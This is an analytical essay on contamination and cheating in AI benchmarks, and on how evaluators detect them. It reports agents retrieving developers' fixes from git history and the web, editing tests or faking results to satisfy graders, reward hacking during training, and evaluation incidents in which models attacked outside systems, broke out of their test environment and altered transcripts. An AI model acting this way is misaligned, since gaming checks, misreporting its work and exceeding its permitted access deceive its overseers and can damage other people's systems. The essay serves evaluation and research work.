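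All three models recited material that they could hardly have worked out. GPT-5.2 reproduced the Django login fix described earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task identifier but gave details of a bug in Django's username check and the developers' fix, including the line numbers.

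An exact comment or line number in a model's output is strong evidence of exposure because the model couldn't infer it from the bug report. But OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model could recite, so nobody can use the audit to correct a score. If a model fails to recite a task, that is only weak evidence that it wasn't exposed to it. The model may need a different prompt, or may have retained just enough to help once it is given the code.

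Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimate the share of tasks affected by leakage. Human experts gradually revealed each bug report to the model and checked whether it added correct details it had not been given. For every model they tested, more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified showed clear signs of leakage, and for more than 18% the model recalled part of the actual fix or its tests. I expect the lower figure is closer to what most people mean by a leaked answer, but both figures depend on the experts' judgement.

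Signs that a model has seen the answers, such as naming the correct file, can also come from a good guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time on projects outside it.

A cruder check is to take away what the model would need to work out the answer. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public, and reported the results in the model's system card, a published report on its tests, risks and safeguards. On BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, the model scored 86.9% with search tools and 24.0% with no tools and no reasoning before it answered. Some of the answers it gave without tools were long and included real deduction. When Anthropic counted only the short ones, 15.1% were correct. Anthropic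 regards that figure as a better upper limit on memorisation; the true figure may be lower, since the model may have known some of the facts from ordinary web pages. The limit is rough, because a model might also recall more when it can reason first.

### The flawed tests in the same audit

OpenAI's audit also examined why models fail. OpenAI ran o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks it did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, a figure that has been widely quoted.

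*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports the figure as a share of "failed tasks". This is not quite right, because o3 may have solved some of the 138 tasks in many of its runs.

In 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, the tests required details of the developers' own solution, as in the Pylint example. In another 26, they checked for behaviour that the task never mentioned. One of these comes from SymPy, a mathematics library, whose developers had fixed three bugs in a single change. The task describes one of the bugs, but the tests check all three. The remaining seven had other problems.

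Unfair tests increase the advantage of having seen the answers, so the difficulty they add doesn't offset the help that recall gives. A model that has memorized the fix can supply the function name that the Pylint tests require, whereas an equally good programmer who hasn't memorized it fails. OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

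Bad tests can also be too lenient. Rajan had a language model write deliberately wrong fixes for 49 of the benchmark's tasks, and at least one wrong fix passed the tests for 14 of those tasks. OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find tasks with lenient tests because it started from the tasks that o3 had trouble passing.

### Comparing old and new tasks

A model cannot have memorised an answer that did not exist when its training data ended. If it does much worse on later tasks, one possible reason is that it had memorised answers to the earlier ones. According to *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), the original SWE-bench paper reported no correlation between a task's difficulty and its date, and later researchers have cited this as a sign that contamination matters little. That comparison dates from 2023, and nobody can repeat it for current models because every SWE-bench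 task predates the end of their training data.

New tasks may also be harder than old ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19 of 110 tasks (17.3%) created after its release. The newer tasks come from a different benchmark, so memory may not explain the whole gap of nearly 30 points.

A high score is easier to interpret when the tasks are newer than the model's training data. Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the model's training data ended, so it cannot have memorised the official solutions. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. However, the olympiad has only six problems, and some may resemble older ones.

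Wu and colleagues give the model the beginning of some unusual lines from a project and see whether it can complete them, which would suggest that it trained on the project. They then check whether the project's code already included the fix when the model's training data ended. On three models with known training data, this method ranked a contaminated task above a clean one about 90% of the time. After they removed the tasks it flagged, the ten best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard lost more than 20% of their original pass rate on tasks of medium difficulty. The loss shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025, which they attribute to better generalisation.

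However, many of the tasks left after this filter are ones whose fix the developers later rewrote or removed. That code may be harder to repair for reasons unrelated to memory, in which case stronger models would lose less even if they had memorised just as much.

### Writing new versions of old tasks

Evaluators can avoid the problem of unequal difficulty by changing the existing tasks as little as possible. Chen and colleagues disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, and reordering and partly rewriting the code. They kept the bugs and what the programs do the same. In one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions on the original and 217 on the disguised version to reach the same fix.

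Across all 500 tasks, disguising the tasks lowered three models' pass rates by 6.0, 8.4 and 11.2 points. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the bug reports had almost no effect.

The researchers applied the disguise to the 110 newer tasks to check that it did not make tasks harder in themselves. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise did not add difficulty, but the sample is too small to be conclusive. The same model had lost about a quarter of its passes on SWE-bench Verified, and a similar loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

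The drop also measures the loss of general familiarity with the code, not just of memorised answers. A programmer who knows Django well would be slower too if someone renamed everything in it. Knowing Django is part of the ability to fix bugs in Django, but the disguised score is a better guide to how the system will do on a company's private code.

Anthropic took a similar approach to CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. It found most of the benchmark's questions and answers in Claude Mythos Preview's training data. It then rewrote 100 items so that the answers changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competitors' models all scored higher on the new versions than on the originals. Finding the answers in the training data therefore did not prove that they had raised the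 score.

The new versions may have been slightly easier, and they would not reveal every kind of inflation. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, training on some of a benchmark's items also raised scores on items the model had never seen, so scores on new questions in the same style can be inflated too. Detecting that requires a different test of the same ability. For MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, Anthropic could not write enough equivalent questions and left the score out of the system card.

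### Keeping the test private

Unpublished questions cannot reach the training data through the web, but the company may still receive them when an evaluator runs the test on its servers. A private test can also resemble public ones closely enough that practice on the public ones helps. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for faults the way Rajan did.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, found that private benchmarks saturate about as readily as public ones. A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. The study measures this with an index based on the best score, *s*₁, the fifth-best score, *s*₅, and the number of test items, *n*:

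- SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]
- Saturation index = exp(−[(*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE]²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the models is small compared with the expected error, SE. It rated saturation as high or very high for 29 of 60 benchmarks. The researchers used √*n* in place of *n* so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate, and the count depends heavily on that choice. On a 400-item test with scores of 90% and 86%, the index is 0.86, or "high". With the ordinary formula for the error, it would be 0.05, or "low". The researchers report that switching formulas barely changes the ranking of the benchmarks but leaves only 18.3% in the same category.

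The finding about privacy comes from comparing 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones. A change in one private benchmark's status would move that group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The result is also weak evidence about contamination, because saturation depends on the gaps between models' scores, not on why the scores are high. Leaked answers push the scores together if they help every leading model equally, but can pull them apart if they help only one. A private test can saturate because the models have mastered the task. A public and a private benchmark could therefore saturate at the same speed even if leaks had inflated every score on the public one. The result is a reason not to expect secrecy alone to keep a test useful, but it doesn't show that leaks are harmless.

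### How much leaked answers add to the score

Suppose a model scores 80% on a test, 30% of the items leaked, and the model passes 95% of the leaked ones. The overall score is a weighted average of the two groups, so the pass rate on the clean items is:

(0.80 − 0.30 × 0.95) / 0.70 = 73.6%

Evaluators often know roughly how many items leaked but not how the model did on them. If the model passed 80% of all items and 30% of the items leaked, its lowest possible pass rate on the clean items is (0.80 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 71.4%, which assumes it passed every leaked item. If leaks never hurt performance, and the leaked items are otherwise no harder than the rest, the clean pass rate is at most 80%.

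The assumption about difficulty affects the estimate. If the leaked items were easy ones that the model would have passed 85% of the time anyway, its score without any leak would have been 77%, and the leak added three points rather than the 6.4 estimated from the clean rate. Easy items may well leak more often, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that the easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have an equivalent in the training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites earlier research in which models did far better on the coding problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar. That comparison has the same problem, because common problems are both easier and more widely copied.

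The definition of a leak matters even more. Chen and colleagues count 18% of tasks as leaked under one definition and 65% under another. For a model that scores 80% overall, the minimum pass rate on the clean tasks would be 75.6% with the first figure and 42.9% with the second.

### Anthropic's memorisation check

Anthropic avoided choosing a single definition of memorisation when it checked Claude Mythos Preview's results on SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks. A version of Claude compared each proposed code change with the developers' fix and rated the probability of memorisation from 0 to 1. It treated distinctive comments as signs of recall, as well as identical code that could have been written differently. It was told to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also looked for copied comments.

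Anthropic then recalculated the scores at every possible cut-off, removing a task for all the models if any model's attempt at it was rated above the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.7, which removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the original lead was 13.1 points (93.9% against 80.8%). Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

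A filter like this can lower a score even when nothing has leaked. For example, a model that passes all 40 easy tasks and 36 of the 60 hard ones in a clean set of 100 scores 76%. If the filter removes 20 of the easy tasks because everyone writes the same one-line fix, the model has passed 56 of the remaining 80, and its score drops to 70%. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes treating identical answers in separate sessions as a sign of recall, and that method has the same weakness.

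When Anthropic loosened the filter and put suspicious tasks back, the older models' pass rates fell, so those tasks were harder than average for them. Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed about the same, which Anthropic acknowledges is consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder fixes. But Mythos Preview could also be better at hard tasks, which the auditor is more likely to flag because their longer fixes contain more text to match.

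Comparing tasks of similar difficulty can help separate these explanations. Rajan did so in a study of 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks have difficulty ratings from human programmers. The entries' pass rates were 25.6 percentage points higher on tasks with lenient tests than on the others, but only 14.1 points higher among tasks with the same rating.

The filter also misses a model that remembers what the hidden tests require but writes the code in its own way. OpenAI's audit gives reason to suspect this happens. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a score of 93.9% means about 470 passes, but only 418 tasks remain without the 82 faulty ones. At least 51 of Mythos Preview's passes were therefore on tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written. The model may have remembered the missing details or guessed them from the surrounding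 code, or the reviewers may have been too strict. Anthropic's check is fairly good evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6 at this kind of work, but much weaker evidence that it would fix 93.9% of similar bugs it had never seen.

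## Checking whether the system looked up the answer during the test

A model that didn't see a bug's fix in training may still find it during the test. Agents can run commands, and many can access the web, so they may be able to find the fix in local files or online. Searching the training data won't detect this, because the fix may not be there. Using new tasks doesn't prevent it either, because a model can download a fix published after its training data ended.

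*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats answers acquired during a run as a separate type of contamination. Training contamination depends on how a benchmark relates to a model's training data, so an evaluator can assess it once and reuse the result. Whether a system looked something up depends on the model, scaffold and network settings used in each run. Benchmark creators therefore cannot promise that scores will be free of lookups, and the evaluator has to check each run and report the result with the score.

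### Where the answers are

The web is the most obvious place for a model to look up answers. NIST cites the evaluation company Scale AI, which found that models used search tools to look up answers to benchmark questions. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

The files for a coding task often include the answer. Most programmers use git, a program that records every change to a project. When an evaluator copies a project as it stood before a fix, the copy may still contain the record of later changes, including the fix. In 2025, users of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents were reading later changes in this record.

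Agents can also find answers in files left accessible by accident. CAISI found that agents had discovered the solution to a hacking puzzle in a configuration file. In an early version of *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing software documentation, agents in 6% of runs copied the work of earlier agents, which they could access because they shared a host machine. In another 31% of runs, agents retrieved the developers' original change, even though the benchmark's creators had masked the projects' identities.

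### CAISI's study of its own transcripts

CAISI's 2025 study covered both answer lookup and grader gaming. The models it tested, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, are now well behind the best systems, so its counts describe that generation. CAISI used transcripts it had already collected for other purposes, and three language models reviewed each one. CAISI gave these reviewers a list of known cheating risks, examples of what should and should not count as cheating, the original score and the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5, after people had confirmed the cases of successful cheating.

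CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how the team developed this procedure. Early versions deliberately flagged too much, such as every web search, so that people could review the false alarms and tighten the rules. The intended solutions were especially useful for hacking puzzles, because puzzle designers hide answers in many ways and, without the solution, the reviewers often mistook a legitimate answer for a shortcut.

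| Benchmark | Tasks | How the models passed | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 3 for GPT-5, 1 for o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Read a newer version of the code | 2 for o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Wrote code that satisfied the tests but did not fix the bug | 5 for o4-mini |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | 15 | Caused the required effect without exploiting the intended flaw | Several, across Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o |

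Cybench consists of puzzles from past hacking competitions, in which the player must find a secret string called a flag. Competitors often publish walkthroughs afterwards. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the letters that begin every flag in that competition, and submitted the match. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install software. The model o3 used it to download the latest version of the library it was supposed to repair.

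The grader gaming on CVE-Bench, including the crashed server described earlier, was concentrated in a few tasks where several models found the same loophole. This suggests that the gaming had more to do with flaws in those tasks than with any one model. On a 15-task benchmark, a few such tasks can make up a large part of the score.

Across five models, confirmed cases of looking up the answer on SWE-bench Verified made up 0.1% of runs. All of them came from o3, which did it in two of its 498 runs, or 0.4%. Counting both runs as failures would lower o3's score by only 0.4 percentage points, too little to affect most comparisons.

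Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. CAISI reports flag-guessing results for 14 models. All of them tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, some in most of their attempts, and no guess was right. On CVE-Bench, models edited their own copy of the target's code, presumably trying to weaken the real server. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 tried to make the tests load a newer version of the library, and o4-mini edited test files in eight cases. Claude Opus 4 searched the project's history and found later changes, including one to the tests for the bug it was working on, but never found the fix.

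Models often tried shortcuts that failed, so the low success rate doesn't show that they attempted the tasks as intended. This is less reassuring because a more capable model may succeed with the same approach, as NIST warns in its conclusion to the study.

The study's results cannot be used to rank the models, because CAISI had run different models on different benchmarks with different numbers of attempts. The counts are also lower bounds.

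### Newer models with the web open

Lookups were far more common in a 2026 comparison by Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools. Cursor ran SWE-bench Pro in two settings, as Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. In the standard setting, agents had access to the project's git history and the open web. In the restricted setting, Cursor replaced the history with a single entry before the agent started and blocked all network traffic except downloads from approved software package sites.

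Claude Opus 4.8's score at its maximum effort setting fell 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell 20.7 points, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6's score fell less than one point.

Cursor also had a language model read 731 Opus 4.8 transcripts without telling it which runs had passed. In 57% of the runs, Opus 4.8 had found the developers' fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the git history. In 63% of the runs that passed, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix.

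The 63% is the share of Opus 4.8's standard passes in which it retrieved the fix, and the 14.1 points is how far its score fell under the restrictions. If it had been unable to solve any of those tasks without the fix, its score would have fallen by about 55 points (63% of 87.1). It fell by only 14.1, so the model could apparently have solved around three-quarters of them without the fix. This estimate is too high if the auditing model flagged runs that merely resembled the developers' fix, and too low if the restrictions also removed legitimate help. Either way, most of the standard passes, taken individually, are poor evidence of repair skill, even though the total score overstates that skill by much less than 63%.

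A fix that the model looked up, like one it memorised, can supply the details that an unfair test requires. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark had flagged 200 of its 731 tasks as broken. A score of 87.1% is about 637 passes, so at least 106 of them were on flagged tasks. At 73.0%, or about 534 passes, nearly all of the passes could have come from the 531 tasks that were not flagged.

Cursor has a commercial interest in this result, since Jain recommends tests built from private code and gives Cursor's own benchmark as an example. But the result doesn't favor Cursor's model, which had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the standard setting but trailed it by 4.5 points in the restricted one.

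Jain's conclusion that newer, more sophisticated models look up answers far more often than older ones fits the Claude models in Cursor's runs, but not OpenAI's. On SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.4 lost 3.5 to 3.8 points depending on its effort setting, while the newer GPT-5.5 lost 1.1 to 3.4. AISI caught every model it tested attempting to cheat in its hacking evaluations, often by searching the web for solutions, but found no clear link between cheating and capability. It attributes the differences between models largely to how each developer trains them.

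Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found nearly the opposite pattern across companies. They compared scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified and at first allowed web access. The Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, fetched the project developers' fix in 312 of 439 runs (71%), while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. The DeepSeek and Qwen runs that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all these results and cut off network access.

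A Claude model retrieved the fix in most of Cursor's runs, but Claude models almost never did in Liu and Han's study, which used a different benchmark and different model versions. Jain also notes that attempts to retrieve the fix increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. Using a lookup rate from one study to correct a score from another would therefore be unsafe.

The measured rate of cheating on a benchmark can also become outdated when new models are tested. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, explains that this coding benchmark gave models open internet access because setting up the software was part of the test. In the first results, fewer than 1% of runs showed signs of cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later showed signs of recognising that it was in a benchmark in 49% of runs, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8. In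 one run, Fable 5 noted that the task seemed to match a public change to the project and proposed checking whether it could access the original. Recognising a benchmark and looking up the answer are different behaviours, but they tended to occur together. The benchmark's creators restricted internet access to an approved list of sites.

Sometimes the test environment reveals that a solution already exists. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The copy of jq on the agent's machine was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear when the agent tried to reproduce it. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

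### Running the same tasks with and without access

Cursor's comparison is an example of paired runs. The evaluator gives the same model the same tasks twice, once with access to the suspected source of answers and once without, and keeps everything else the same. If *n* is the number of tasks, *b* the number passed only with access and *c* the number passed only without it, then:

- Gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

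Tasks with the same result in both runs cancel out. This removes much of the problem with comparing old and new tasks, where the new ones might be harder. It also improves on comparing runs that used the web with runs that did not, as in Liu and Han's figures of 96% and 71%. Agents may use the web mainly on hard tasks, or mainly on tasks from well-known projects, so the two groups of runs may cover different kinds of tasks.

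In an invented example with 500 tasks, a system passes 60 only with access and 20 only without it. Its pass rate is therefore eight percentage points higher with access, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6 to 11.4. The 20 tasks passed only without access are probably due to chance, since agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice. Some of the 60 will be due to chance as well.

Chance affects results more than many published comparisons allow for. Liu and Han cite earlier work in which ten runs of the same system on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points. In their own tests on the 45 hardest usable tasks, repeating a run changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks. They calculate that a paired comparison on 447 tasks would detect a true difference of 5.2 points 80% of the time. A comparison on 45 tasks could not detect a difference of any size that reliably.

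By that standard, Cursor's gaps of 14.1 and 20.7 points on 731 tasks are far too large to be noise, but the gaps of one to three points for some models on SWE-bench Multilingual could easily be noise. To interpret gaps that small, an evaluator would need to run each setting several times and check whether the gap exceeds the usual difference between identical runs.

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to program the rules of video games, and 23 of its 72 tasks use whole game projects, most of them public. The researchers ran five combinations of model and scaffold on those 23 tasks, once with the network open and once with it closed. Four of the five retrieved the original code, and all four scored higher with the network open. Each of the 23 tasks is worth 4.3 points, so the individual gaps mean little. If access made no difference and the runs were independent, all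 four would score higher by chance about one time in 16. The transcripts are stronger evidence, because the researchers found directly copied code in those they reviewed by hand.

It is also hard to change only what an agent can access. In *GameLogicBench*, agents in the closed setting received a note saying that they had no internet and should work only from the supplied files. That note might change an agent's behavior even on a task where it would never have searched. Cursor changed both the history and the network, so the gap doesn't show how much each contributed. A fuller design would also block each one separately.

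### Separating lost shortcuts from lost help

The difference between an agent's scores with and without web access reflects more than shortcuts, even when it is measured precisely. An agent without the web loses the published fix, but it also loses documentation, software packages and discussions of similar problems. If the claim is about a programmer's assistant with normal internet access, only the part of the difference caused by losing the published fix should count against the score.

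An evaluator can check whether internet access gave the system a shortcut or legitimate help by reading the transcripts of the runs with access, starting with the tasks that the system passed only in those runs. If the system downloaded the developers' fix, the pass probably depended on a shortcut. If it read the manual for an unfamiliar library and then wrote its own repair, the sealed run removed a resource that the claim about the system's ability allows. Some cases will remain uncertain, such as when the system read both the manual and the fix.

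In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch on medical questions with search on and with search off. The agent is built to search the web and combine what it finds. A language model then checked whether the pages the agent visited contained the answer. In a sample checked by hand, the model missed about one in six of the cases where they did.

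On MedXpertQA, one of the six question sets tested, search raised accuracy from 28.5% to 40.6%, a gain of about 12 points. The agent came across an exposed answer on only 23 of 2,450 questions. Even if it got all 23 right because of the leak, that would explain less than one point of the gain. Nearly all of the gain seems to come from finding relevant medical information, though an evaluator who saw only the gap might have attributed it to contamination.

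The result on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, is much less clear. Search raised accuracy from 72.5% to 87.3%, and the agent came across an exposed answer on 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. Leaks on that scale could explain the entire 15-point gain or only a small part of it. The agent scored 90.2% on questions where its searches returned no suspicious links, which suggests that search also helped legitimately, though those questions may have been easier to begin with. To find out, one would compare scores with and without search, separately for the leaked questions and the rest.

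Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test. That figure matches the difference between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions without a suspicious link (20.8%). A link to a site that hosts data sets or exam questions counted as suspicious even if the agent never opened it. The agent saw an exposed answer on only three of the 149 questions, so exposed answers can have added at most two points to its score.

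### Tests that need search

Some tests require web access. BrowseComp measures whether a system can find obscure facts online, so evaluators can't test this with the network closed. They have to block the leaked answers and leave the rest of the web open.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a correction to the model's BrowseComp score. After the model's release, Anthropic improved its method for detecting cheating and found 11 questions that a team of Opus 4.6 agents had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the sources of the leaks and ran those questions again. The agents still answered eight of the 11 correctly, so the score fell only from 86.8% to 86.6%. Anthropic also found 11 such answers for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered five of those questions correctly when they were rerun.

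These paired reruns cover a handful of questions, and they agree with the estimate from Cursor's data that a system that looks up an answer could often have answered correctly anyway. The opposite error, missing a lookup, can also occur because a blocklist covers only the sites someone thought of. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic used a blocklist, had a model review every transcript, and had people check the ones it flagged. The improved detector later found three more cases among the 2,500 questions.

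Blocking all network access is simpler, but the test may then leave out part of the job. *DoGBench* acknowledges that internet access can be valuable to an agent that writes documentation, but blocks it because the finished documentation is public. The score is therefore evidence of how well an agent writes documentation from the supplied code and material. It is weaker evidence of how well an agent would do if it could also read how other projects explain the same feature, and it gives no credit for skill at that kind of research.

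Cutting off internet access during a test can also break things unrelated to the answers. Liu and Han had to drop eight SWE-bench Verified tasks because their tests call a public web service. OpenCode, one of their scaffolds, downloads a search program the first time it needs one. The download fails offline, so they installed the program in advance. Otherwise OpenCode would have scored lower because of irrelevant difficulty, meaning difficulty unrelated to the model's skill. In a paired comparison, the lower score would look just like the effect of losing a shortcut.

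CAISI found in its records that agents had used the internet mostly to install software. On hacking tasks, they also read documentation and consulted a public database of factored numbers, as a human specialist might. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, but lets agents in its hacking evaluations install packages and visit an approved list of sites. It also rewrote its instructions for CVE-Bench. The old rules forbade looking up further details of the target's flaw, which could have discouraged a model from downloading the target's source code, a normal step for a human researcher. The new rules allow that download but still forbid looking up published attacks and detailed analyses.

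Tests built from private code avoid much of this trade-off. Agents can have ordinary internet access because the fix isn't on the public web, but the evaluator must still remove the fix from the code's history and files. As with any private test, outsiders cannot inspect the tasks.

### When the isolation fails

A rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it. Network controls isolate the model much more effectively, though a capable agent may attack those too. AISI once misconfigured a hacking evaluation, which made it impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed, but AISI acknowledges that it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

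In July 2026, models in another hacking evaluation broke out of their test environment and into an outside company's systems, according to Angulo and colleagues. The evaluators had deliberately relaxed the safety settings for that run. OpenAI first indicated that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scoring system. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it limits what transcripts can prove, because the investigators found that the transcripts themselves had changed. Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring the boundary of the test environment separately and keeping the records where the system under test cannot reach them.

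## Checking whether the grader was satisfied without the task being done

Blocking web access and removing old fixes makes it harder for a system to find the answer, but the system can still game the grader, for example by passing a coding task's tests without fixing the fault. The July 2026 break-in mentioned earlier is an extreme case. According to OpenAI (2026), its models were trying to beat a cybersecurity test.

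### What the evaluator wants and what the grader checks

The problem is older than language models. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes GenProg, an early program that evolved code by trial and error. Asked to sort a list, GenProg produced code that returned an empty list, which passed because the grader checked only that the output was in order.

Grader gaming by AI agents takes several forms:

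- Fitting the visible checks: the code gives the right answers for the cases in the tests but doesn't solve the general problem.
- Changing the check: the agent edits the tests or the software that runs them.
- Reporting a false result: the agent's own code produces the success report that the grader relies on.
- Supplying form without substance: the agent submits something of the right shape to a grader that checks only the shape.

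*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a predictive model and measure its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker, found that it checked only for certain files and numbers, and submitted plausible accuracy figures with an empty file in place of the predictive model. The checker accepted the submission, and only a hidden recalculation exposed the shortcut.

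Sometimes the cheating happens in the scaffold rather than in the model's actions. A developer could write hints for particular tasks into the scaffold, or have it alter the test environment before the model starts. The model's own actions might then look honest, but the score would still be a poor measure of its ability. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) searched benchmarks for loopholes and counted only those that worked with a plain scaffold. They treated a scaffold that patches things in advance as a different kind of cheating. An evaluator can check for this kind of cheating by reading the scaffold's code and rerunning the model with a plain scaffold, though the score may also drop because the original scaffold had useful tools.

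A score can also be wrong when the model hasn't gamed the grader. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that WildClawBench, a benchmark of long tasks for agents, gave full credit to an empty submission. A reviewer who checks the transcript for suspicious behaviour may miss this error, because the model may not have done anything suspicious.

### How training can reward gaming

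In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the program accepts a wrong solution, training reinforces the behaviour that produced it. Researchers therefore call gaming the scoring program "reward hacking".

Graders used for training have the same weaknesses as graders used for testing. Rajan had a language model write one deliberately wrong solution for each of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training. The tests accepted the wrong solution on four of the 16 tasks that gave a usable result. The sample is small, but the tests might have accepted more wrong solutions if Rajan had tried more than one per task.

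In the experiments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models could replace the function that tested their code. During and after training, they replaced it with checks that did nothing, checks that covered only the easiest cases, or tests that agreed with their own wrong answers. The researchers could identify these cases because they also ran a separate evaluation that the models could not change.

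Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%). R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, took them in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The two models differ in all of their later training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Two Claude 4.5 models, whose training also includes reinforcement learning, took no shortcuts on the same tasks. Whether a model takes shortcuts presumably depends a good deal on what its training rewards and what else the training includes.

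Developers can try to withhold the reward for gaming. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one team graded each code change in a separate environment, had a language model judge every solution that passed, and gave zero reward to those it classified as successful hacks. This should reduce gaming, but any gaming that the judge misses still earns the full reward. Training could therefore favour the forms of gaming that are hardest to detect.

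### Tasks with no honest pass

It is usually hard to tell whether a pass was honest. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided the problem by building tasks that no honest solution can pass. They had a language model alter the tests in tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, so that the tests contradict the task description. One test expects a wrong value in the "one-off" version, while two tests require incompatible results in the "conflicting" version.

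The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times with feedback. They were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any agent that passed had therefore broken the instructions. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also checked that neither the original fix nor an unchanged program could pass the altered tests. They discarded 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because the original fix or the unchanged program passed.

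| Tasks | Altered tests | Instructions | GPT-5's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | One-off | Strict | 76% |
| SWE-bench | Conflicting | Strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench | Conflicting | Looser | 66% |
| SWE-bench | Conflicting | Strict, with a way to end the run and ask for a person | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench | One-off | Strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Conflicting | Strict | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench | Conflicting | Loose | 92% |

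Changing the instructions cut the same model's cheating rate on the same contest problems from 92% to 1%, so a cheating rate is not a fixed trait of a model. Giving models the option to ask for a person cut o3's rate from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero for the models tested, but it also lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks.

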